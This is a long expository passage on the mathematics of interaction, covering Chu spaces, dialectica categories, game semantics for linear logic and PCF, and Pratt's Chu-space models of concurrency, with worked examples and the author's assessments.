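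Some of these recipes produce duplicate rows or columns. If two rows have the same entry in every column, choosing between them doesn't affect the outcome, so one of them is redundant. The same is true of columns. Merging all duplicates gives what Devarajan and colleagues call the biextensional collapse of the table. Duplicates can appear even when the starting tables have none. Barr (1999) warns that the tensor of two tables with no repeated rows may have repeated rows, and Or provides an example.

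### Or with itself

Write 0 for waiting and 1 for pressing, so that the entry of Or at (a, x) is "a or x". In Or ⊗ Or there are four possible functions h and four possible functions k, which makes 16 candidates for a column. A candidate qualifies if "b or h(a)" equals "a or k(b)" in all four cases:

- If a = 0 and b = 0, then h(0) = k(0).
- If a = 0 and b = 1, then k(1) = 1.
- If a = 1 and b = 0, then h(1) = 1.
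- If a = 1 and b = 1, both sides are already 1.

The only freedom left is the common value of h(0) and k(0). Call it c. So just two of the 16 candidates are columns:

| Or ⊗ Or | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither teammate presses | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second presses | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first presses | 1 | 1 |
| Both press | 1 | 1 |

This is a bell with three buttons. In both columns, h(a) is "a or c", so the second teammate faces a pressed button exactly when the first teammate or some third person has pressed one. The third person follows from the requirement that both tables agree, even though the definition doesn't mention one.

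The last three rows are the same. Merging them leaves the rows 0, 1 and 1, 1, which is Or again, so two people with a button each can do no more to the bell than one person can. Since Or is its own dual, Or ⅋ Or is the transpose of the table above, with two rows and four columns. Merging its identical columns also leaves Or, so ⊗ and ⅋ give the same result for this table after merging.

### Solo with itself

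Solo has one column, so there is only one possible h and one possible k, and a single candidate for a column of Solo ⊗ Solo. To qualify, it would need the first teammate's bit to equal the second's for every choice of rows. That fails as soon as one chooses silence and the other rings. Solo ⊗ Solo therefore has four rows and no columns. Two people can't each have the sole say over one bell, and the tensor expresses this by leaving nothing for the column side to be. (Without columns nothing distinguishes the four rows, so they collapse to one.)

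We compute Solo ⅋ Solo from the dual Solo^⊥, which has one row and two columns, 0 and 1. Solo^⊥ ⊗ Solo^⊥ has a single pair of rows, and the functions h and k each pick a column. The entries must agree, so both functions pick 0 or both pick 1, which gives a table with one row and two columns. Swapping rows and columns gives Solo again, so the two deciders have coordinated and act as one.

So ⊗ and ⅋ differ here. There isn't even a morphism from Solo ⊗ Solo to Solo ⅋ Solo, because it would have to send the column of Solo ⅋ Solo back to a column of Solo ⊗ Solo, which has none. Every proof in the part of linear logic with ⊗, ⅋, ⊸ and negation gives a morphism of Chu spaces, so A ⊗ B ⊢ A ⅋ B, which logicians call MIX, has no proof in general. Girard's coherence spaces do satisfy MIX. Unlike coherence spaces, Chu spaces over {0, 1} also distinguish 1 from ⊥, interpreting 1 as Solo^⊥ and ⊥ as Solo.

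### Strategies and co-strategies

After Chu's thesis the construction was, in Barr's words, "more-or-less forgotten, not least by me". Linear logic revived interest in it. In the summer of 1987 Barr brought Girard a copy of the 1979 book at a meeting in Boulder, Colorado. According to de Paiva and Pratt's *Preface* (2006), four speakers there (Barr, Seely, Martin Hyland and de Paiva herself) discussed modelling linear logic with ∗-autonomous categories.

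The bells and buttons example above uses a later interpretation of the tables. In *Games semantics for linear logic*, Lafont and Streicher (1991) called a table a game, its rows strategies and its columns co-strategies, and used an "evaluation bracket" for the result of playing a strategy against a co-strategy. According to *The Double Category of Paired Dialgebras on the Chu Category* (2018), they were the first to treat the case of plain sets. De Paiva and Pratt credit them with the first paper to connect linear logic with games. Their definition also covers finite-dimensional vector spaces, topological spaces and coherence spaces.

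Lafont and Streicher interpreted every propositional connective, including !, which Chu's construction had not covered. In de Paiva's summary of their definition, !P has the same rows as P, and a column of !P assigns to each row a finite collection of columns of P that all give that row the same entry. The column side can thus test the same row with several columns of P.

With Solo as ⊥ and Solo^⊥ as 1, a row of P is a morphism from 1 to P, and a column of P is a morphism from P to ⊥. There are two morphisms from 1 to ⊥, one for each possible entry, and composing the row with the column gives the one for the entry where they meet. Since a cut is a composition, one play of the game is a cut between someone who supplies P and someone who uses it.

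These games have no moves, however. Each side chooses a complete plan, and the two plans determine the result. In *Games and sequentiality*, a June 1992 message about recent work on games, Curien (1992) put the word "abstract" beside the names of Lafont, Streicher and de Paiva. *Games in the Semantics of Programming Languages* describes their model as "not intensional", unlike the ones that Samson Abramsky and others began publishing in 1992. An intensional model records how a proof or program gets its result as well as what the result is.

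A variant of Or shows that a collapsed table may not record whether the two sides moved together or one after the other. Suppose the column side can see whether the row side has pressed before deciding. It then has four plans: never press, always press, copy the row side, or do the opposite. If the row side waits, these plans give 0, 1, 0 and 1. If the row side presses, they all give 1. Two of the four columns are therefore duplicates, and the table collapses to Or.

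### The dialectica categories

De Paiva's dialectica categories come from an interpretation of arithmetic that Kurt Gödel published in the journal *Dialectica*. She developed them in her 1988 thesis and in a variant that Girard suggested. The variant uses the same tables over {0, 1} as Chu's construction but replaces the equation for morphisms with an inequality, r(a, g(y)) ≤ s(f(a), y). A 1 in the first table must stay 1 in the second, but a 0 may become a 1. This allows more morphisms, with six from Or to itself compared with two in Chu's version. It also makes ⊗ simpler, because every pair of functions h and k counts as a column and the entry is 1 only if both tables give 1. Or ⊗ Or then has all 16 columns, and Solo ⊗ Solo has one, in which the bell rings only if both people choose to ring it. The two deciders can therefore disagree, which Chu's tensor rules out, and the bell stays silent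 when they do. Because of the inequality, 0 and 1 are no longer interchangeable labels, so negation has to exchange them as well as swap rows and columns. In the original version from the thesis, g also depends on the row a, as it does in the lenses behind open games.

### Verdict

Chu's theorem is a real result about categories, since it gave an unlimited supply of examples where there had been only a handful. It does less well on the test for insight, which is about interaction. The tables show that MIX has no proof, but so does a direct search for a cut-free proof, which fails after two steps. It was also already obvious that two people can't both have sole control over a bell. The strongest candidate for an insight is Or ⊗ Or, where the third button appears without being put in by hand. That calculation is pleasing, but the situation it describes was already easy to understand. The construction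 does provide a simple model of one-shot interaction that treats both sides exactly alike, so anything proved about rows also holds for columns. That makes it a natural starting point for later work that treats the rows as an agent's options.

Payoffs can be entries in a Chu space, so the Prisoner's Dilemma can be written as a Chu space over pairs of numbers, but the theory doesn't use the order of the payoffs. The morphism equation depends only on whether two entries are equal, so relabelling the elements of K changes nothing in the theory as long as no two get the same label. If 0 and 1 are exchanged in Or, for example, the bell rings only if neither side presses. Someone who wants to hear it should press in the original game and wait in the new one, yet the two tables have the same morphisms to themselves and the same tensor square, up to the relabelling. No construction that uses only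 this structure can find a Nash equilibrium, because equilibria depend on which payoffs are larger. Probabilities can also be entries, but none of the operations averages them.

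## Game semantics from 1992: proofs and programs as strategies

Game semantics records the order in which the two sides act, which Chu spaces leave out. In one version of Or, the column side sees the row side's choice. Written as a table, this version collapses to plain Or, but as a game it has seven positions: the start, two after the row side has waited or pressed, and four after the column side has replied. One can still recover the table by listing each side's strategies and playing them against each other.

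Clairambault's *A Tale of Additives and Concurrency in Game Semantics* credits Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz, in the 1960s, with the idea that a formula is valid if its defender can win a dialogue about it. Blass's *A game semantics for linear logic* (1992) applied this idea to all of propositional linear logic, whose connectives already distinguish one player's choices from the other's. Abramsky and Jagadeesan's *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic* (2013, first issued as a report in 1992) changed some of Blass's rules and got a much closer fit between strategies and proofs.

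### Formulas as games

In Abramsky and Jagadeesan's version, a game has a set of moves, each belonging to Player or Opponent; a set of legal positions; and a rule that determines which infinite plays Player wins. Player stands for the proof or program, and Opponent for whoever uses or tests it. Opponent moves first, the two alternate, and whoever can't move on their turn loses. A strategy gives Player at most one reply in each position it can lead to. It is winning if Player wins however Opponent plays.

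The connectives become rules about who chooses and who may change boards (the rows for & and ⊕ follow Blass):

| Formula | How to play it |
|---|---|
| A^⊥ | Play A with the two players swapped |
| A & B | Opponent chooses A or B, and they play that |
| A ⊕ B | Player chooses A or B, and they play that |
| A ⊗ B | Play both, and only Opponent may switch between them |
| A ⅋ B | Play both, and only Player may switch between them |
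| A ⊸ B | Play A with the players swapped, alongside B, and only Player may switch |

To win an infinite play of A ⊗ B, Player must win every component in which the play is infinite. In A ⅋ B, winning one such component is enough.

The vending machine from the section on linear logic has type C ⊸ (T & S), and a sale takes four moves. The customer, as Opponent, asks for tea. The machine switches to the game C and asks for a coin. The customer pays, and the machine switches back and delivers the tea. If the type were C^⊥ ⊗ T instead of C^⊥ ⅋ T, Player could not switch games, so the machine would have to deliver the tea without first asking for a coin. The rule that kept resources separate in linear logic now determines who can use information from one game in another.

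### Beating a grandmaster

A novice can do well against Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov by playing both at once, with Black on one board and White on the other. A screen keeps the grandmasters from seeing each other's boards. The novice waits for the grandmaster who has White to open, makes the same move on the other board, and copies the reply back. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the novice either beats one of them or draws with both. Abramsky and Jagadeesan take this example from Lafont and Streicher, whose own games were tables without moves, and trace the idea to a 1976 book by John Conway.

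This copycat strategy is the meaning of the axiom A ⊢ A, or A^⊥ ⅋ A. It works for every game A, and the novice needs to know nothing about chess except how to recognise a move. It fails under the rule for ⊗, because the novice would have to answer each move on the board where it was made, which takes skill. The game version of contraction, A ⊸ (A ⊗ A), also fails, because the player faces opponents on two boards but has only one board to copy from.

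### Playing together, then hiding the middle

A cut joins a strategy σ for A ⊸ B to a strategy τ for B ⊸ C. Each strategy's moves in B serve as the other's incoming moves. Deleting the moves in B from the resulting plays leaves a strategy for A ⊸ C.

Numbers make a good small example. Abramsky and McCusker, in *Game Semantics*, represent a number as an exchange in which Opponent asks what the number is and Player answers. Joining the number 4 to the function that adds one goes like this:

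1. The environment asks the function for its output.
2. The function asks for its input.
3. The strategy for 4 answers "4".
4. The function answers "5".

The second and third moves take place in the middle game. Hiding them leaves only the environment's question and the answer "5", which is the strategy for the number 5. Composing a copycat strategy with another strategy only adds moves that are then hidden, so copycats are the identity arrows of this category.

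Abramsky and Jagadeesan proved that if σ and τ are both winning strategies, they can't exchange moves in B forever while the environment waits. If they did, the play in A and C would stop after finitely many moves, so B would be the only infinite component. Then σ could be winning only if Player won the play in B, while τ, which plays B with the sides swapped, could be winning only if Player lost that same play. The combination can't get stuck either, because whichever strategy has to move next has a move. They point out that a winning strategy corresponds to a process that never deadlocks and eventually does what its specification requires. By their theorem, joining two such processes along a matching interface gives another one.

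### What went wrong with Blass's games

In Blass's games the position determines who moves first, and in ⊗ Player moves whenever it is Player's turn in either component. This agrees with the switching rule above except in a tensor of two games that both begin with a move by Player, where Player has to open both at once. Dually, Opponent may have to open both sides of a ⅋ at once. Abramsky and Jagadeesan traced most of the trouble to this special case.

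Composition isn't associative, for example. Suppose that Opponent starts in A and C, and Player starts in B and D. A ⅋ that has any component for Opponent to start must itself wait for Opponent. Take three strategies:

- σ plays A ⊸ B and opens in A.
- τ plays B ⊸ C and has to wait.
- υ plays C ⊸ D and opens in D.

If σ and τ are joined first, the result plays A ⊸ C, which includes a game that Opponent starts, so it has to wait. When υ is then joined, υ moves immediately and play opens in D. If τ and υ are joined first, their combination has to wait, and σ opens in A. Because the result depends on the order in which the strategies are joined, Blass's games do not form a category. Two proofs that differ only in the order of their cuts can also have different meanings. Clairambault notes that Blass never claimed associativity.

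Blass's games also make too much valid. Weakening holds, because Player can ignore an extra game. In Abramsky and Jagadeesan's version, Opponent can open in the extra game and Player may have no reply. Blass worked out exactly which formulas built from ⊗, ⅋ and negation are valid in his games. They are the ones that come, by substitution, from classical tautologies in which no letter occurs more than twice. One example is

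((A^⊥ ⅋ B^⊥) ⊗ (C^⊥ ⅋ D^⊥)) ⅋ ((A ⅋ C) ⊗ (B ⅋ D)),

which linear logic doesn't prove even with weakening added. Under Abramsky and Jagadeesan's rules, Opponent can defeat a copycat here. Opponent opens in A, and Player copies the move into A^⊥. Opponent switches to C^⊥, and Player copies that move into C. Opponent then plays in B. Player would like to copy this into B^⊥, but Player made the last move in A^⊥ ⅋ B^⊥, so it is Opponent's turn there. For suitable choices of the four games, Player has no other move. In Blass's version Opponent would have had to open B and D together, which gives Player a way out through D^⊥.

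A different problem appears if every play has to end, because one side then always has a winning strategy, as David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953. Player can therefore win A ⊕ A^⊥ by choosing whichever of A and A^⊥ is winnable at the start, which makes the law of excluded middle valid even though linear logic had rejected it. Blass, in *Is game semantics necessary?*, considers this a defect because Player must analyse A completely before making the first move. For chess (ignoring draws), that would mean knowing which colour can force a win. Player can use a copycat strategy without such knowledge, which suggested counting only strategies that work the same way whatever games the letters stand for.

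### Every good strategy is a proof

Completeness normally means that every valid formula has a proof. Full completeness is the stronger property that every strategy of the right kind is the meaning of some proof.

Abramsky and Jagadeesan proved this for formulas made from letters, negated letters, ⊗ and ⅋, with the MIX rule, which puts two unrelated proofs side by side. MIX holds for games because Player may switch between the two games in a ⅋ but doesn't have to. The strategies in the theorem are winning, history-free and uniform. A strategy is history-free if Player's reply depends only on Opponent's latest move, and uniform if replacing the games for the letters with larger ones only extends the strategy.

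Proofs in this fragment have a standard form called a proof net, which links each occurrence of a letter to an occurrence of its negation. The links are acceptable if deleting one of the two branches below every ⅋ leaves no closed loop, whichever branches are deleted. By the theorem, every uniform, history-free winning strategy comes from exactly one such net, and every net gives such a strategy. Roughly, a strategy that does not depend on the games chosen for the letters can only copy moves. If its replies also depend only on the last move, it must always copy from a given place to the same other place, and those pairs of places are the links.

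For instance, A ⊗ A ⊸ A ⊗ A has two nets. One links left with left and right with right, and the other links left with right and right with left. So there are exactly two strategies of the required kind, even if A is as complicated as chess. The long formula above has only one way of linking its letters. If we keep the branches for A, A^⊥, D and D^⊥, the links between them close a loop through the two tensors, so the formula has no proof.

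Clairambault writes that Hyland and Ong soon removed the need for MIX. Adding & and ⊕ took until 1999, when Samson Abramsky and Paul-André Melliès published a model in which strategies can make several moves at once. This also restores associativity, because σ and υ can both make an opening move. Clairambault argues that the model worked because it used positions, not simply because it was concurrent. In *Resource modalities in tensor logic*, Melliès and Tabareau draw the more radical conclusion that games are more basic than linear logic, and propose a logic in which negating a formula twice need not give back the original.

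### A puzzle about sequential programs

PCF is a small programming language that Dana Scott devised for studying functions. It has numbers, truth values, conditionals, recursion and functions that can take other functions as arguments. Two pieces of PCF code are observationally equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the result of a complete program. A model is fully abstract if it gives two pieces of code the same meaning exactly when they are observationally equivalent.

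Gordon Plotkin showed in 1977 that the standard model, which uses Scott's continuous functions, isn't fully abstract. This is because the model contains parallel or, a function similar to the bell with two buttons. It returns "true" as soon as either argument is true, even if the other never finishes computing. No PCF program can do this, because a program has to examine one argument first and gets stuck if that argument never finishes.

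For example, suppose two programs each test a function f by checking that f(true, loop) and f(loop, true) are true and that f(false, false) is false, where "loop" is a computation that never ends. If f passes, the first program returns 0 and the second returns 1; otherwise, neither finishes. No function written in PCF passes, so the programs are observationally equivalent. But the standard model contains the parallel-or function, which passes, so the model gives the two programs different meanings.

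Robin Milner proved that PCF has essentially one fully abstract model of the usual ordered kind, but he built it from PCF programs. Hyland and Ong (2000), in *On Full Abstraction for PCF*, acknowledge the result's importance but say it adds little to what one can learn from the syntax. They wanted an independent description of what sequential programs can do.

Three groups used games to build a fully abstract model of PCF. Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria obtained their results in June and September 1993 and present them in *Full Abstraction for PCF* (2013). Hyland and Ong independently reached the same model at almost the same time, and Hanno Nickau independently obtained essentially Hyland and Ong's version. In these games a player who asks about one argument must wait for the other side to move, so there is no strategy for parallel or. Turn-taking still allows some strategies that no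 PCF program defines, and two further restrictions remove them.

### What a player may remember and when it may answer

An innocent strategy depends only on the part of the play called Player's view. Every move after the first has a pointer to the earlier move it responds to. When Opponent makes a move that points to one of Player's earlier moves, Player's view omits everything in between.

Abramsky and McCusker illustrate this with a program that isn't innocent. It takes a function f, runs it on an input, and secretly sets a flag if f ever looks at the input. Afterwards it reports whether the flag is set. There are two kinds of play:

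- The environment asks for the result. The program asks f for its output, f answers at once, and the program reports "unused".
- The environment asks for the result. The program asks f for its output, f asks for its input, the program supplies it, f answers, and the program reports "used".

In the second play, the question about the input and its reply come between the program's question to f and f's answer, so they drop out of the view. If f gives the same answer in both plays, the program has the same view in both, and an innocent strategy must give the same report. No purely functional program can detect whether f used its input in this way.

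Abramsky and colleagues restrict memory differently. Their strategies for PCF are history-free, and the moves carry labels that distinguish separate uses of the same argument.

Bracketing treats each question as a left bracket and each answer as a right bracket, and requires every answer to close the most recent open bracket. Suppose the environment asks for a result, the program asks f for its output, and f asks for its input. Three questions are now open, and the program must answer the one about the input first. Answering the environment immediately would break off the call to f, which requires a special control instruction that PCF doesn't have.

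The two restrictions match features of programming languages exactly, as Abramsky and McCusker's summary shows:

| Restrictions on a deterministic strategy | Kind of language |
|---|---|
| Innocence and bracketing | purely functional |
| Innocence only | functional, with early exits |
| Bracketing only | functional, with stored variables |
| Neither | functional, with both |

In the third case, for instance, every strategy is an innocent strategy combined with a memory cell. So a sequential program with a memory cell can do exactly what dropping the innocence condition allows.

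A program that adds x and y by evaluating x first has a different strategy from one that evaluates y first, though no PCF program can tell them apart. *A Concrete Representation of Observational Equivalence for PCF* (2010) explains that full abstraction holds only after one treats as equal all strategies that no innocent test can distinguish. The model doesn't need a fixed order of evaluation. Castellan, Clairambault and Winskel (2015), in *Parallel full abstraction for PCF in concurrent Hyland-Ong games*, obtained the fully abstract model from strategies that run in parallel.

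### Loader's limit

The identification step poses a serious difficulty even in finitary PCF, which has truth values but no numbers. Each of its types contains only finitely many programs up to observational equivalence, but no algorithm can list them for every type. Ralph Loader's *Finitary PCF is not decidable*, which circulated from 1996 and appeared in 2001, proves this by encoding an undecidable problem about rewriting strings as a question about whether programs are equivalent. An algorithm for deciding equivalence would therefore also solve the string problem.

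The games do not avoid this problem. Abramsky and colleagues point out that each function type of finitary PCF has infinitely many strategies, even though these fall into finitely many classes. Their model describes exactly which processes a sequential functional program can carry out, but no general method can decide from it whether two of those processes compute the same function. They conclude that a description in terms of processes is the best one can hope for.

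### From games to verification

Adding stored variables makes equivalence easier to check. A surrounding program with variables can count calls and record their order, so it can distinguish many programs that a surrounding PCF program can't, and fewer different strategies have to be treated as equal. In Idealized Algol, roughly PCF with variables and commands, two programs are equivalent exactly when they have the same complete plays, meaning plays in which every question gets an answer.

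A well-known example is a program that sets a private variable to 0, runs an unknown command, and then loops for ever if the variable is still 0. It is equivalent to a program that just loops, because the unknown command can't access the private variable. Composition hides what happens to that variable. Neither program has a complete play, so their sets of complete plays are equal, which shows that the programs are equivalent.

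Dan Ghica and Guy McCusker showed in *Reasoning about Idealized Algol Using Regular Languages* (2000) how to calculate such comparisons for programs with finite data and no recursion, whose arguments may be functions but not functions that take functions as arguments. The complete plays of such a program form a regular language, one that a machine with finitely many states can recognise, so a computer can check whether two of these languages are equal. In 2002 Luke Ong used machines with a stack to show that the comparisons are still decidable one level up, and in 2003 Andrzej Murawski proved that they are undecidable at the next level.

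Abramsky, Ghica, Murawski and Ong built a model checker on this basis and described it in *Applying Game Semantics to Compositional Software Modeling and Verification* (2004). The checker can analyse a program with missing parts, since it treats their behaviour as moves by Opponent. Its models are also compact, because the visible plays omit operations on local variables.

CompCertO, which Jérémie Koenig and Zhong Shao presented in 2021, uses the same ideas on a larger scale. It extends CompCert, Xavier Leroy's C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, whose original theorem covered whole programs. In CompCertO, a component receives calls as questions, may make calls of its own, and eventually answers. The proof must also relate a question in C, such as a function call with its arguments, to the same question in assembly language, where the arguments are in registers and on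 the stack. The result covers components compiled separately and then linked, which is how programmers normally build software.

### Why would anybody want to win?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* (2001), the logician Wilfrid Hodges raises an objection to logical games in general. If winning is to explain anything, there should be a realistic story in which someone is trying to do something that amounts to winning. Without such a story, "a winning strategy exists" is just a colourful way of stating a mathematical condition. Hodges calls this the Dawkins question, after Richard Dawkins's question about whose good evolution serves.

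Several replies are available. Blass describes Opponent as a client requesting data and Player as a server, which wins if it never gets stuck when it has to act. In his survey, Curien describes Player as a student and Opponent as an examiner who tests the student's proof. The philosopher Mathieu Marion answered Hodges in *Why Play Logical Games?* (2009) by arguing that people who assert something take on a duty to defend it when challenged, and that logical games set out what that duty involves.

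Blass's reply works well for software, since people who run servers do want them to respond. But Player doesn't need to share that wish. Opponent has even less of a motive, because people who use a client usually want the server to succeed. Opponent plays to win only because the proof has to cover the worst case. Hodges's objection counts against treating these games as a theory of agents, but it doesn't affect the mathematics, because every theorem above can be restated without mentioning what anybody wants.

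### Verdict

Game semantics passes the test for insight more clearly than anything earlier in this history. The PCF results characterize exactly which processes a sequential functional program can carry out, which nobody had managed to do without referring to the programs themselves. Composing two winning strategies always gives a winning strategy. Innocence rules out the program with the secret flag, and regular languages turned some questions about program equivalence into routine computations. Loader's theorem is an insight of the third kind too, though it limits what the games can do. The knowledge is also rather scattered, and *Causal Investigations in Interactive Semantics* describes game semantics as a loose collection of technical settings, not a single theory.

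These games describe what players can do. One side wins and the other loses, and neither prefers one win to another. A winning strategy must succeed against everything Opponent might do, so Player never has to predict Opponent's moves. A Nash equilibrium, by contrast, depends on what the other players actually choose. In *The game semantics of game theory*, Hedges (2019) observes that people wouldn't usually regard either the system or its environment in game semantics as an agent, and uses open games to connect game semantics with game theory.

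## Chu spaces as a universal model, from 1992: events, information and physics

Game semantics describes the order of events by replacing the table with a game played in moves. Vaughan Pratt of Stanford University instead kept the table and used it to represent time. In 1992, as de Paiva and Pratt recount, Pratt and Vineet Gupta treated the rows of a Chu space as events and the columns as the possible states of a process. Pratt later promoted Chu spaces as a general language for mathematics, and he and others have applied them to the mind, perception and quantum physics.

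### Ponies, coins and trains

Suppose Anna and Ben each want a pony ride. Write 0 for a ride that hasn't happened and 1 for a ride that has. If there are two ponies, the children can ride independently, and the table has four columns:

| | Start | Only Anna has ridden | Only Ben has ridden | Both have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's ride | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's ride | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Anna has to go first, the third column disappears. If there is only one pony but the children can ride in either order, all four columns remain. The table is therefore the same for one pony as for two, although the children can ride at the same time only if there are two.

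*Transition and Cancellation in Concurrency and Branching Time* (Pratt, 2003) separates the two cases by adding a third value for an event in progress, which can be written ½. Two independent rides then have nine columns. With one pony there are eight, because the column with ½ for both rides is missing. Similarly, three children with two ponies have 26 of the 27 possible columns.

Another value, ×, means that an event has been cancelled and can no longer happen. It shows when a choice takes place. Suppose a vending machine sells tea and soup. One customer pays and then chooses, while another chooses and then pays. With only 0 and 1, both have the same four columns. With × they differ (each column lists the coin, the tea and the soup in that order):

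| Process | Columns |
|---|---|
| Pay, then choose | 000, 100, 11×, 1×1 |
| Choose, then pay | 000, 10×, 1×0, 11×, 1×1 |

The column 100 is the state in which the customer has paid and both drinks are still available. Only the customer who pays first can reach it. Pratt's final version uses all four values, which stand for before, during, after and "instead".

Computer scientists could already make both distinctions, for example by using several labelled copies of the same event. Pratt wanted a single row for each event, and he proved that two values are then too few to separate three cases: rides in either order, independent rides, and rides that always happen together. Both rides start at 0 and can end at 1, so the columns 00 and 11 must be present. All three cases treat the children alike, so 01 and 10 are either both present or both absent. That leaves only two possible tables for three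 cases. The proof depends on having one row per event, because 0 and 1 are enough if the start and end of each ride have separate rows. Pratt acknowledges that his third value amounts to this encoding. He also says that traditional models, which consider only states, are sufficient for verifying hardware and software.

The tensor has a natural meaning for these tables. Suppose two trains, one behind the other, pass through two stations. The four visits are the events of the tensor, and Pratt compares its columns to crosswords. Each is a two-by-two square in which every line across is a possible state of one train's journey and every line down is a possible state of one station's traffic. With three values, a sequence of two events has five states: 00, ½0, 10, 1½ and 11. We can count the crosswords by looking at the first train:

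- If its state is 00 or ½0, the second train hasn't reached any station, which gives one crossword each.
- If its state is 10 or 1½, the second train may be before, at or past the first station, which gives three each.
- If its state is 11, the second train may be in any of its five states.

The total is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 13. If the trains are the endpoints of one time interval and the stations are the endpoints of another, these are the thirteen ways the two intervals can be related, such as one coming before, overlapping or containing the other. James Allen had listed them in a well-known system for reasoning about time. Pratt points out that researchers had worked out such lists by hand for various models of time, whereas the tensor produces them automatically.

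In 1991 Carolyn Brown, Doug Gurr and Valeria de Paiva had already put related tables to practical use. They applied de Paiva's dialectica categories to Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that consume and produce tokens. They verified an error-correcting message handler by finding a morphism between it and a simpler handler without error correction.

### A table for every category

Pratt's claim that Chu spaces are universal rests on two theorems. The one from 1993 shows that sets with an n-place relation embed in the Chu spaces over a set of 2ⁿ values. The relation "x is less than y" has two places, for example, and "x times y equals z" has three. Each element of the set becomes a row of the Chu space, and a function preserves the relation exactly when it is the forward half of a Chu morphism. For groups the theorem uses eight values, because multiplication is a three-place relation.

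Pratt's web page *Chu Spaces* gives a short proof. For a binary relation R, the columns are the pairs (S, T) of subsets such that whenever x R y, x is in S or y is in T. The entry for an element records whether it is in S and whether it is in T, so each entry has four possible values.

1. Suppose f preserves the relation, and let (S, T) be a column of the target. If x R y, then f(x) R f(y), so f(x) is in S or f(y) is in T. The elements that f sends into S and those that it sends into T therefore form a column of the source, as the backward function requires.
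2. Suppose instead that x R y but f(x) and f(y) are not related. Let S be everything except f(x), and T everything except f(y). This is a column of the target, because the only pair it excludes is not in the relation. Tracing it back gives a pair of subsets with x outside the first and y outside the second, which is not a column of the source. So f isn't part of any Chu morphism.

In 1996 Pratt showed that every small category (one whose arrows form a set) embeds in the Chu spaces over its own set of arrows. In the cooking example from the first section, the table for a boiled potato has a row for each way of getting it and a column for each thing you can do with it, and the entries are the complete recipes. In general, the rows for an object B are the arrows f into B, the columns are the arrows h out of B, and the entry is h ∘ f.

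An arrow k from B to C sends each row f forward to k ∘ f and each column h of C back to h ∘ k. The morphism equation is then h ∘ (k ∘ f) = (h ∘ k) ∘ f, which is associativity of composition. Conversely, let (φ, γ) be any Chu morphism from B's table to C's. Applying the equation to the identity arrows of B and C gives φ(1_B) = γ(1_C). The left side is an arrow into C and the right side is an arrow out of B, so both equal some arrow k from B to C. Applying the equation to 1_C and any row f gives φ(f) = k ∘ f, and applying it to 1_B and any column h gives γ(h) = h ∘ k. So every Chu morphism between these tables comes from exactly one arrow.

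This proof is so easy that we should expect less of the theorem. It uses only the two laws that define a category, and the table entries are the category's own composites. We can't learn anything from the theorem about groups, processes or minds that we didn't put in. Fitting a theory into Chu spaces is also no evidence for the theory, since any other small category would have fitted too.

The theorem about relations is more informative because the number of values doesn't grow with the structure. Eight values are enough for a group of any size. But an embedding need not preserve the operations of linear logic. De Paiva and Pratt describe a standard embedding that preserves ⊗ but not ⊸. It represents each plain set by a table with every possible column. The tensor of two such tables is the table for the set of pairs. Applying ⊸ gives a table whose rows are the functions, but this table generally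 lacks some of the columns in the table for the set of functions.

Pratt also had to correct a version of the second theorem in which the rows must be the elements of the object represented. In his message *Set theory vs category theory*, he credits Peter Freyd with noticing that an object without elements has a table without rows, which can't record which arrows leave the object. Pratt added a condition to exclude the problem cases. In *Structure from sorts, properties, and composition* (Pratt, 2011), he put "universal" in quotation marks and had moved on to a broader construction that generally lacks the duality.

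How few values a subject needs to fit into Chu spaces matters more than whether it fits, because entries drawn from a small set of values can't simply store the whole structure.

### Choosing the same way in every table

A proof in linear logic has to work whatever its letters stand for. A proof of A ⊸ A, for instance, gives a morphism from every table to itself. The table Or has two morphisms to itself, the identity and one that always presses the button. One could arbitrarily choose the second for Or and the identity for every other table, but no proof gives that combination. To show that Chu spaces match linear logic exactly, Devarajan and colleagues needed a condition that excludes such arbitrary choices and keeps all the proofs.

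Pratt had first tried dinaturality, a standard condition that requires the choices to fit together along morphisms, but it wasn't strong enough. Linear logic has only one proof of (A ⊸ A) ⊸ (A ⊸ A), which returns whatever it receives, but Pratt found another dinatural choice for this formula. In a 1997 message, *ReplyToPratt*, he recalls that Gordon Plotkin had insisted all along on a condition that uses relations.

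A relation between two tables links some rows of one to rows of the other, and some columns to columns, so that the entry where a linked row and column meet in one table equals the entry where their partners meet in the other. Chu morphisms are a special case. A family of choices is logical if linked inputs give linked results. Devarajan and colleagues proved that for formulas built from ⊗, ⅋ and negation, the logical families over {0, 1} correspond one to one with the cut-free proofs. The theorem does not cover the units 1 and ⊥, and it does not add the MIX rule, as Abramsky and Jagadeesan's theorem for games does.

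They started with coherence spaces, which embed in Chu spaces and for which a similar theorem with MIX was already known. This gave them a proof net for each logical family, though the net might be in several unconnected pieces. They then showed that in Chu spaces information flows between the pieces, and deduced that there can be only one piece. The result settles which constructions work uniformly for all tables, but it doesn't describe any particular table, such as the one for the ponies.

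### What a morphism preserves

If there is a morphism from P to Q, some facts about P must also hold for Q. Johan van Benthem worked out which ones in *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* (2000). He defined a flow formula as a statement about a table over {0, 1} that uses only the following:

- "the entry at row a and column x is 1", or "is 0"
- "and" and "or"
- "there is a row a such that"
- "for every column x"

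Morphisms preserve all flow formulas. If P has a row with some such property, the forward function maps it to a row of Q with the same property. If a property holds for every column of P, it holds for every column of Q, because the backward function maps each column of Q to one of P. Van Benthem proved the converse, that any first-order statement (one about individual rows and columns, not sets of them) that every morphism preserves is equivalent to a flow formula.

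For finite tables, he also showed that there is a morphism from P to Q exactly when every flow formula without free variables that is true of P is also true of Q. So whenever there is no morphism, some such formula is true of P but false of Q. For example, there is no morphism from Solo to Or because Solo has a row with a 0 in every column, which lets the row side guarantee silence, and Or has no such row.

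A morphism need not preserve what the column side can guarantee. In Or, the column side can make the bell ring whatever the row side does. In Solo it can't, even though there are two morphisms from Or to Solo. This theorem is about interaction as well as the formalism, because it identifies which facts about the two sides' powers a morphism preserves.

### Minds, bodies and pet rocks

René Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that act on each other, and his critics asked how they could. Pratt offered an answer in *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* (1995). The rows of his table are events in the body, and the columns are states of the mind. An entry of 1 means the event has left an impression on the state, or equivalently, that a mind in that state can infer that the event happened.

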